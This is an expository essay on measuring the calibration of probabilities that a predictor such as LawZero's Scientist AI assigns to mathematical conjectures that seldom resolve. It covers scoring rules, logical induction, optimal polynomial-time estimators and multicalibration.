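# Validating a predictor's calibration on mathematical claims that rarely resolve

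## Probabilities for mathematical claims and how calibration is scored

People and computer programs can both assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved. The probability that a predictor assigns to a claim being true is called its *credence* in that claim. Credences are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given a credence of 80% are true. Calibration is normally checked by waiting for the answers and counting how many claims were true. This is easy for weather forecasts, because the answers come the next day, but the answer to an unproven mathematical claim may take a decade or never come.

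Suppose that a scheme for AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend) works only if some conjecture is true, such as that no fast algorithm can construct misleading arguments whose flaws a judge with limited time will miss. A predictor gives the conjecture a probability of 85%. To decide whether to rely on the scheme, the developers need to know how far to trust that number. Nobody may ever prove or refute the conjecture. Even a proof would be little help in judging the number, because one true claim is compatible with a credence of 70%, 85% or 99%. Calibration can be measured only over many resolved claims, and conjectures of this sort rarely get a *resolution*, meaning a proof or refutation.

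### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to get trustworthy probabilities of this kind from a system called Scientist AI. Its core component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. LawZero mainly wants to use the system to guard other AI systems by estimating the harm their actions would do. It also expects the system to speed up research in AI safety and other fields, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A safety researcher with such a tool would soon ask it about unproven conjectures. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as still under way, so the case for the Predictor's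 calibration is theoretical for now.

The theory comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which proposes training the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. These are the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they fit a fixed dataset. The Predictor can assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Calibration is part of what the paper means by an honest predictor.

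Before training, a sorting step enters direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said it. A theorem with a verified proof enters the data as true, but for a published conjecture the data records only that its author conjectured it. Whether the conjecture is true remains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity for the Predictor to estimate. The paper specifies what the sorting step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them and averages over the results. In the paper's mathematical example, a good proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

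Given everything in the data, the Predictor's ideal answer for rain in 2030 is a number between 0 and 1, but its ideal answer for a mathematical claim is exactly 1 if the claim follows from the axioms and exactly 0 if it contradicts them. An output of 0.85 for such a claim reflects only how much computation the Predictor lacked. Bengio and colleagues recognise this kind of uncertainty and leave quantifying it to future work. Their accuracy results hold in the limit of ever more data and computing power.

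They do show that one kind of error dies out if training converges on the ideal posterior for nearly all the questions users ask. The error is a confident answer where the ideal answer is not confident. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, this is an output above 0.9 where the ideal is below 0.8, or an output below 0.1 where the ideal is above 0.2.

Under this definition, a credence of 0.85 in a hard conjecture is not an error if the axioms prove the conjecture, which makes the ideal 1. It is also not an error if the axioms refute the conjecture, which makes the ideal 0, because 0.85 is below 0.9. A predictor that gave 0.85 to every hard conjecture, true or false, would therefore pass. Convergence would eventually rule it out, but only once it had enough computing power to tell the true conjectures from the false ones, and by then nobody would need the 0.85. The theory gives no guarantee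 for middling credences at the computing power people actually have, so their calibration has to be measured.

### How a settled fact can have a probability

A mathematical claim is already true or false, but a reasoner with limited computation may be unable to work out which, so it can use a probability. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from known axioms, and a reasoner can have plenty of it even when no facts are missing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent might be sure of the exact mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what that description implies.

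Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a mathematical claim that a computation can settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in logic every statement implies a true one. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The claim about the digit must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain. If the claim is false, the same argument makes its negation certain. So a reasoner that fully obeys the laws of probability must already know every digit of π. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states the general result that probabilities satisfying all the logical constraints give 1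 to the actual output of every computation that finishes.

Someone who has not computed the digit should give the claim a credence of about 10%, because the digits of π appear to be evenly spread. The digit is not random, but 10% is right because about one in ten claims on a long list of this kind will be true. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) explain in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that such probabilities concern sentences whose truth values one has not calculated, and involve no random variables. The right probability also depends on how much computation the predictor can use. After a little work with a computer, the right credence for the digit is 0 or 1. Two predictors that can use different amounts of computation can give the same conjecture probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 and both be calibrated.

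It is harder to assign a probability to a conjecture than to a digit, because it is unclear which list of claims the conjecture belongs to. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They asked by how much, and no accepted rule gives the answer. *Logical Induction* (2016) offers one formal proposal, the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

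### Calibration and its scores

Scoring a language model's credences requires extracting them first. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three main ways to do this. One can ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, or ask "True or False?" and read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word. The results may differ, so a calibration score applies to a model and an extraction method together. Keeling and Street suspect that none of these methods may track a real degree of belief inside the model, if there is one. The credences can still be scored, because scoring only compares them with whether the claims are true.

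Take $N$ resolved claims, and write $p_i$ for the credence in claim $i$ and $y_i$ for its truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false. In the formal definition, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives for predictors in general, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P] = P.$$

In words: among the claims with credence $p$, the share of true ones is $p$, for every $p$ that the predictor uses. With finitely many claims, one groups similar credences into bands and draws up a *reliability table*, which lists for each band the number of claims $n_b$, the average credence $\bar p_b$ and the share of true claims $\bar y_b$. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the table into the average gap, weighted by the size of the bands:

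$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert .$$

Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 to ten claims, nine of them true, and 0.6 to ten others, six of them true. In each group, the predicted probability equals the fraction of claims that are true, so the ECE is 0. A predictor that gives 0.75 to all twenty claims also has an ECE of 0, because fifteen of them are true. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the same point about a constant answer of 60% where 60% of the cases are positive.

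For a developer choosing between alignment schemes, the constant answer is worthless. It has no *discrimination*, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher credence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. With $N_1$ true claims and $N_0$ false ones,

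$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{p_i>p_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{p_i=p_j\}\Big).$$

The twenty claims make 15 × 5 = 75 pairs of a true and a false claim. For the predictor with two levels, the true claim has the higher credence in 36 pairs, the two tie in 33, and the false claim has the higher credence in 6. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (36 + 16.5)/75 = 0.70. The constant answer ties in every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the credences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

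The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between credence and truth, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Of the ten claims given probability 0.9, nine are true, with a squared error of 0.01 each, and one is false, with a squared error of 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Of the ten given 0.6, six are true, with a squared error of 0.16 each, and four are false, with a squared error of 0.36 each, for an average of 0.24. The average over all twenty claims is 0.165, compared with 0.1875 for assigning 0.75 to every claim.

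If a claim is true with probability $q$, the expected squared error of reporting $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. A score with this property is *strictly proper*; *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the notion of a proper score back to at least Winkler and Murphy in 1968. With the absolute error $\lvert p-y\rvert$, the best report for any claim more likely true than false would be 1, so the score would reward false certainty.

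The expected value of any proper score also splits into parts, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the score of a constant answer equal to the *base rate*, the share of true claims in the set. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.1875, the miscalibration is 0 and the discrimination is 0.0225, which gives 0.165 again. Murphy's 1973 version for the Brier score uses "resolution" for the discrimination term, which can be confusing here because resolution also means settling a conjecture. The uncertainty term makes Brier scores on different sets of claims hard to compare. If 95% of the claims are true, a constant answer of 0.95 scores 0.0475 with no discrimination.

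The *logarithmic score* is proper too:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac1N\sum_i \Big(y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big).$$

Some papers, including *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), leave out the minus sign and treat higher values as better. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors. A false claim with a credence of 0.99 gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and raising the credence to 0.999 increases the penalty only to 0.998. The same change raises the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9, and at a credence of exactly 1 it is infinite.

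A third predictor shows how the measures can give different results. It ranks the same twenty claims in the same order as the two-level predictor, but inflates the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.9.

| Credences for the two groups of ten | ECE | Brier | Logarithmic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 throughout | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.562 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.70 |

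The inflated credences discriminate as well as the calibrated ones, and both proper scores still put them behind the constant answer.

Twenty claims are far too few to test calibration. If only 70% of claims given a probability of 0.9 were true, at least nine would still be true in about 15% of samples of ten. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, exactly nine of ten such claims are true only 39% of the time, so its ECE on a small sample will usually be above 0. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, even when calibration stays the same.

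ECE has other defects. Errors in opposite directions within one band cancel out. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bands could change which of two models looked better calibrated. Without bands, a small change in credences can cause a large change in ECE. A predictor that gives 0.5 to one true claim and one false claim has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.51 to the true claim and 0.49 to the false one, its credences are more accurate, but its ECE rises to 0.49.

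Near certainty, expected calibration error (ECE) can instead make serious miscalibration look small, which may matter more for alignment. A predictor that assigns 99.9% probability to lemmas that hold 99% of the time has an ECE below 0.01, yet the lemmas fail ten times as often as predicted. If an argument needs fifty such lemmas and their failures are independent, the predicted chance that all of them hold is about 95%, but the actual chance is about 60%.

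### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

These scores are meaningful only if the credence and the recorded outcome concern the same question. A conjecture raises at least four questions: whether it is true, whether given axioms prove it, whether anyone will resolve it by a certain date, and whether a particular model can resolve it.

Truth and provability differ because of *independent sentences*, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. If the axioms prove only true claims, a claim is at least as likely to be true as to be provable, and the difference between the two probabilities is the probability that the claim is true but unprovable from those axioms. For some claims, independence would settle whether they are true. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a finite check of a counterexample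 refutes it. So if the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it, it is true.

Whether a conjecture will be resolved by a given date is a separate question from whether it is true or provable. A refutation also counts as a resolution, so a false conjecture may be very likely to be resolved soon and a true one very unlikely. A forecaster might reasonably give the same conjecture an 85% chance of being true, an 80% chance of being provable and a 5% chance of being resolved before 2030. The chance of resolution by a given date also depends on technology, and forecasters have had to revise it considerably in 2026, as AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

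The developers of the alignment scheme mostly need the probability that a claim is true. If their scheme fails whenever a certain kind of misleading argument exists, it doesn't matter whether anyone can prove that no such argument exists. For a scheme that must come with a proof as a certificate, it also matters whether the claim is provable and whether someone can find the proof.

A predicted probability that a model will resolve a conjecture needs to specify a budget, because success depends heavily on how much the model's users spend. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, in versions written for the proof checker Lean. With 50 dollars per attempt, the models resolved 147 of them, or 30%. With 200 dollars per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100.

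Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, scored credences of exactly this kind. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. After they removed the problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained, and the model resolved nine. Their reliability table looks like this:

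| Stated chance of resolving | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The average stated chance was 0.617, and the model resolved 10.3% of the conjectures. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would have earned. The AUROC was 0.714, so the ranking had some value even though the numbers were far too high. (The last row rests on a single conjecture and carries almost no information.)

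This is strong evidence that the model was overconfident about its ability to resolve the conjectures, but it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident about their truth. The model could have had perfectly calibrated credences about which of the 87 conjectures are true and still have produced this table, because the 78 it failed to resolve may still be true. Counting unresolved conjectures as false makes every predictor that gives open conjectures high credences look overconfident. Leaving them out avoids that mistake, but then the score covers only the conjectures that somebody resolved.

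## Logical induction and formal standards of calibration for undecided sentences

We need a standard other than the outcome to judge a credence in a conjecture that stays open. A theory that supplies one must allow a reasoner with limited computation to be unsure of theorems. It must also rule out some credences, so that 0.85 can be a bad credence in a sentence that nobody ever decides.

### Earlier probabilities on sentences

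In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman set conditions for probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Sentences that the axioms prove get probability 1, and those they refute get 0. If the axioms rule out two sentences both being true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that meet these conditions are called *coherent*, and they amount to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling every sentence of the language. Coherence reasonably describes where a reasoner should end up after unlimited thought, but a reasoner with limited time can't achieve it.

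The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that in Bruno de Finetti's version of this argument, the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Someone with a sensible credence of 10% that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 would lose to anyone who had looked the digit up. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking sought a weaker ban on Dutch books that a bounded reasoner could respect. On approaches like his, the law that B is at least as probable as A whenever A implies B applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication, which leaves open what credences to hold before then.

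Abram Demski's 2012 prior was computable and became coherent in the limit. As far as *Logical Induction* records, Demski was also the first to state formally that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should keep a positive probability. But coherence in the limit puts almost no constraint on the probabilities at any finite time, which are the only ones an evaluator sees. For example, a reasoner could be 100% sure that a slow program outputs 0 on the input 7, and also 100% sure that it outputs 1, until the program finishes.

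### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction keeps the idea of a Dutch book but limits the computing power of the bookies. Its definition has four ingredients.

The first is a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$ that grows as more sentences are proved. For example, $D_n$ could be the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs would also work.

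The reasoner publishes a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$, and has to buy and sell at that price. A share in $\varphi$ is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a credence of 75%.

A *trader* is an algorithm that produces a strategy for each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. The trader is *efficient* if it can write down the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.5. It would buy the sentence below 0.5 and sell it at 0.5 or above, and so profit at any price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others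 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

The last ingredient is a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has resolved. The definition considers every *world*, meaning an assignment of true or false to all sentences, that agrees with the theorems in $D_n$ under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Write $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a portfolio in world $\mathbb{W}$ and $T_i$ for the trade on day $i$, including the cash spent or received. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

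$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. The trader's possible losses then stay within some fixed sum, while its possible gains grow without limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears in the deductive process, the trader could lose everything it has spent, but that is only 50 cents a day for finitely many days. After that, the sentence is true in every remaining world and each further day adds 50 cents of certain profit, so the trader exploits the prices.

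A trader can also make money on sentences that never resolve. In another example from *Logical Induction*, the axioms prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ alone. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once the disjunction is proved, the twenty shares are worth at least ten dollars in every world consistent with what has been proved. A reasoner that kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so credences in undecided sentences can be bad by this standard.

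Prices that no efficient trader exploits satisfy the *logical induction criterion*, and a reasoner with such prices is a *logical inductor*. A theorem shows that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. To construct one, the proof lists all efficient traders, makes versions of each with losses capped at 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and adds all these versions together with rapidly shrinking weights. On day $n$, it finds prices at which this combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point in place. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because it contains a scaled-down copy of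 that trader, and this would contradict the bound on its gains.

The criterion has many consequences because a trader can profit from any pattern that an efficient algorithm can detect and the prices ignore. For instance, if a fast program lists theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, even if a proof of $\varphi_n$ takes far longer than $n$ days to find. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

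### The calibration theorems

The calibration results concern a sequence of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ that a fast program can write down. The axioms must prove or refute each sentence, though the shortest proof may be enormous. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the axioms prove $\varphi_i$ and 0 if they refute it. The credence being tested is $\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i)$, the price of $\varphi_i$ on day $i$.

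*Recurring calibration* is the formal counterpart of one row in a reliability table. Choose two rational numbers $a < b$, and let the weight $w_i$ be 0 if the credence $\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i)$ lies outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ and 1 if it lies well inside. Near the edges the weight changes gradually, over a margin that may vary with $i$, because traders need continuous rules. Suppose that the weights add up to infinity, so that the reasoner never stops using credences in this band. Consider the weighted share of true sentences:

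$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

If this share converges as $n$ grows, its limit is in $[a,b]$. If it doesn't converge, it still has a limit point in $[a,b]$, which means that it comes arbitrarily close to some number in that interval infinitely often.

A reasoner can satisfy this and still be holding back. It could give 80% to sentences it is sure of, to make up for a low share of truth among its other 80% claims. *Recurring unbiasedness* covers such cases by allowing far more ways to choose the weights. Any weights between 0 and 1 will do if they add up to infinity and an efficient, continuous rule can compute them from the history of prices. The rule might select every third sentence, or the sentences that contain a certain symbol, or those for which the price of some related sentence is high. For every such choice, the average bias

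$$B_n = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - t_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The band weights from the previous theorem are one permitted choice.

A limit point at 0 is a weak guarantee, because $B_n$ could be far from 0 nearly all the time and still come back to it infinitely often. *Unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees convergence under a condition on timing. Suppose the weights are zero except on days $f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < \dots$, where $f(n) > n$ and a program can compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$. Suppose also that a program can find the truth value of the sentence for day $f(n)$ in time proportional to $f(n+1)$. Then $B_n$ tends to 0. The timing condition leaves enough time to work out whether each scored sentence is true before the reasoner has to commit to a credence in the next one.

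### Clusters and distant digits of π

The guarantee is only "recurring" because the right credences look badly calibrated forever on at least one sequence of sentences. *Logical Induction* constructs this sequence from clusters of sentences, with sizes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in the $k$th cluster are all true if the digit of π in position $\text{Ack}(k,k)$ is even, and all false otherwise. The Ackermann function Ack grows so fast that, in its usual version, $\text{Ack}(3,3)$ is 61 but $\text{Ack}(4,4)$ has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

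A reasoner that can't predict the parity of such digits should give 50% to every sentence. (It could look up the first three digits, but those clusters contain only 111 sentences.) The 3rd, 7th and 61st decimals of π are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three clusters are false, true and false. Nobody can compute the next digits. Suppose for illustration that both are even:

| Cluster | Sentences in it | Truth value | Share true so far | Gap from 0.5 |
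|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | false | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | true | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 100 | false | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,000 | true (supposed) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 10,000 | true (supposed) | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Each cluster makes up more than 90% of all sentences up to that point, so the gap exceeds 0.4 at the end of every cluster, however many sentences have been scored. Between a false cluster and a true one, the running share of true sentences rises through 50%. The reasoner looks perfectly calibrated on those rare days, and the recurring theorems guarantee nothing more than this here.

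Open conjectures can form clusters too. If a hundred lemmas about an alignment scheme all depend on the same hardness assumption, together they provide about as much evidence about calibration as a single claim.

The paper argues against checking conditional credences, a natural remedy given that anyone who knows the first sentence of a cluster should be certain of the rest. In practice we want the plain credence in a sentence, and recovering it from conditional ones would require averaging over $2^{n-1}$ possible histories of the first $n-1$ sentences, with a small error in each. The theorem on feedback offers another remedy, which is to score so few sentences that each answer is available before the next credence, but past the third cluster this means waiting longer than anyone could.

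The paper uses a definition of apparent randomness to show that 50% is the right credence here. A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if, under every selection rule of the kind allowed in recurring unbiasedness, the share of true sentences among those selected tends to $p$. The simplest candidate is the sequence of claims "the digit of π in position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7". If these claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, a logical inductor's credence in the $n$th claim on day $n$ tends to 10%. Its credence in each particular claim still goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process reaches the digit.

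The cluster sentences fail this definition because the fraction of them that are true never converges. A weaker version considers only selection rules that pick few sentences between one day and the much later day on which an answer could be available. If the digits are hard to predict, the clusters are pseudorandom with frequency 50% under this version, and the corresponding theorem implies that the credences converge to 50%. A credence is then good if no efficient rule could do better, regardless of the running frequency. Both examples assume that the digits are unpredictable.

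### Sentences that never resolve

All the calibration theorems leave out independent sentences. The quantity $t_i$ would be 0 for both such a sentence and its negation, because the axioms prove neither. The credences in the two tend towards a sum of 1, so scoring them by provability would make even a good reasoner look overconfident.

For these sentences, the theory offers *non-dogmatism*, meaning that the credence in an independent sentence converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that starts with one dollar. It buys one share when the price falls below a half, another when it falls below a quarter, another below an eighth, and so on, and never spends more than its dollar. Since the axioms cannot refute the sentence, there is always a world in which all these shares pay out. If the price went to 0, the trader's possible gains would be unbounded.

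The limiting credence in an independent sentence $\varphi$ is also bounded away from 0 and 1. It is at least $C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ and at most $1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$, where $C$ is a fixed positive constant and $\kappa(\varphi)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $\varphi$. For any sentence of realistic length, these bounds exclude very little of the interval between 0 and 1. The limiting credences must be coherent with one another, so a sentence never ends up less probable than one that implies it, but these theorems give no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.7 for a given sentence taken alone.

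If Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic will keep its credence in the conjecture below 1 forever, by at least a fixed margin, even as the deductive process confirms one even number after another. Gaifman had asked for the opposite, that credence in "every $x$ has the property" should approach 1 as the instances accumulate. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can meet Gaifman's demand and also be non-dogmatic and coherent in even a very weak sense. A credence that never reaches 1 for a claim of this form is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bad predictor.

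### What an evaluator can do with the theorems

Taken literally, the logical induction criterion cannot be tested, because no finite record of credences can confirm or violate it. If one changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. It could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, for example, and keep all its guarantees. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed budget is comparable at best to a single day's prices, which the theorems do not constrain.

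There is no general way to compute how long the bad days can last. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which the credence stays above a chosen level such as 0.99. If such a function existed for all levels below 1, an algorithm could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable. The algorithm would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the sentence's credence is still below after the day the function gives for that level. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its credence stays away from 1 and the second search succeeds. No algorithm can decide provability, so the function can't exist. Better rates might hold for narrower families of sentences, and the paper leaves open the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence.

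The guarantees also concern sequences of sentences, while the developer of an alignment scheme has one conjecture, which belongs to many sequences. The claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32, for example, could belong to a list of claims about other inputs or a list about other outputs. The theorems apply to all of these lists at once, so there is no need to choose between them. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, so the credence in any one sentence could be anything, even if that sentence is in every list.

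The condition on feedback is the hardest to meet for research mathematics. For the bias to converge, one would have to wait for each scored conjecture to resolve before recording the next credence. If resolutions take years, that gives a handful of data points per career. For conjectures that never resolve, only the weaker theorem applies, and even that requires the axioms to decide them.

Even so, the theory identifies tests that a good predictor should pass. Its proofs describe traders that would profit from a particular fault, and each trader's strategy is also a way to detect that fault. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a practical version of logical induction, with very fast traders and a limited domain, and leave its performance as an empirical question. An evaluator can instead use the traders to test an existing predictor. This involves measuring bias both overall and on every subset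 that a simple rule can select, including rules that use the predictor's own credences, and counting each cluster of linked claims once. Bets on logically related claims can be scored without knowing whether the claims are true, and a later section describes such tests on real models.

The reply is right about which tests to run, but interpreting their results takes ordinary statistics. Suppose a predictor gives 80% to 200 unrelated conjectures and half of them turn out true. The shortfall is more than ten standard deviations, and nobody should excuse it on the grounds that a logical inductor can predict badly on finitely many days. A pass is harder to interpret, because it shows only that none of the rules tried so far found a bias among the resolved claims.

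### Optimal estimators

Part of the difficulty is that logical induction never specifies a population of questions. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts from one. Its opening example is a bet on whether the licence plate number 7614829 is prime. About one number in sixteen near that size is prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) The number is composite (271 × 28,099), but 24% was still right in the same sense that 10% is right for the chance that an unknown digit of π has a particular value.

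The general definition takes a set $L$ of questions whose answer is yes and, for each size $k$, a probability distribution over the questions one might face. Write $\chi(x)$ for the answer to question $x$, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a fast algorithm $P$ such that for every other fast algorithm $Q$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-\chi(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x)-\chi(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

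where $\varepsilon(k)$ shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows. The two expectations are expected Brier scores, so no fast algorithm beats $P$ on average by more than a vanishing amount.

Calibration then follows from accuracy. Suppose $P$ gives credences in some band to a share $m$ of the questions, and these credences are too high by $g$ on average. An algorithm that copies $P$ but subtracts $g$ within the band lowers the expected Brier score by $m g^2$. Optimality limits this reduction to $\varepsilon$, so $g$ can be at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$. The right correction may differ for each size $k$, which is one reason Kosoy needs an assumption about *advice*, a short string that the algorithm receives for each size without having to compute it.

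Two optimal estimators for the same problem can differ only by an amount that vanishes on average. So for a given distribution of questions and limit on computing time, there is essentially one right set of credences. The logical induction criterion does not determine credences this precisely for sentences that have not yet resolved.

An optimal estimator of a suitable kind exists for every problem if the algorithms may use enough advice, but computing the advice may take a lot of computation or even be impossible. Kosoy's constructive result covers problems for which a fast program can generate random questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries all short programs on a large sample of such questions, selects the one with the lowest squared error, and runs it on the new question.

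That condition is a serious restriction for research conjectures. Kosoy is confident that "7614829 is prime" deserves a probability, since a direct test settles it in a known amount of time. The case is much less clear for "there are no odd perfect numbers", because no one can say in advance how long a resolution would take, and a bet on the claim might stay open forever. The case is weaker still for the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. A conjecture that an alignment scheme depends on will usually be more like the claim about perfect numbers than the one about 7614829.

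### Calibration on every group that a test can pick out

The idea of checking bias under many selection rules also arose in research on algorithmic fairness, where it comes with finite error bounds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers a lender that predicts who will repay. If the lender assigned everyone in a poor community the community's average repayment rate, its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are likely to repay. Similarly, a predictor that gives 0.7 to every conjecture in graph theory could be calibrated for the field as a whole while underrating the conjectures that are most likely to be true.

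Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which is defined for a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, each with a fast test for membership. A predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group and every credence $v$, the share of positive outcomes among the group's members given credence $v$ is within $\alpha$ of $v$. (The full definition allows for credences that occur too rarely to judge.) The groups may overlap. For conjectures, they might be "statements about primes", "statements with a numerical check up to a million" or "statements that something exists".

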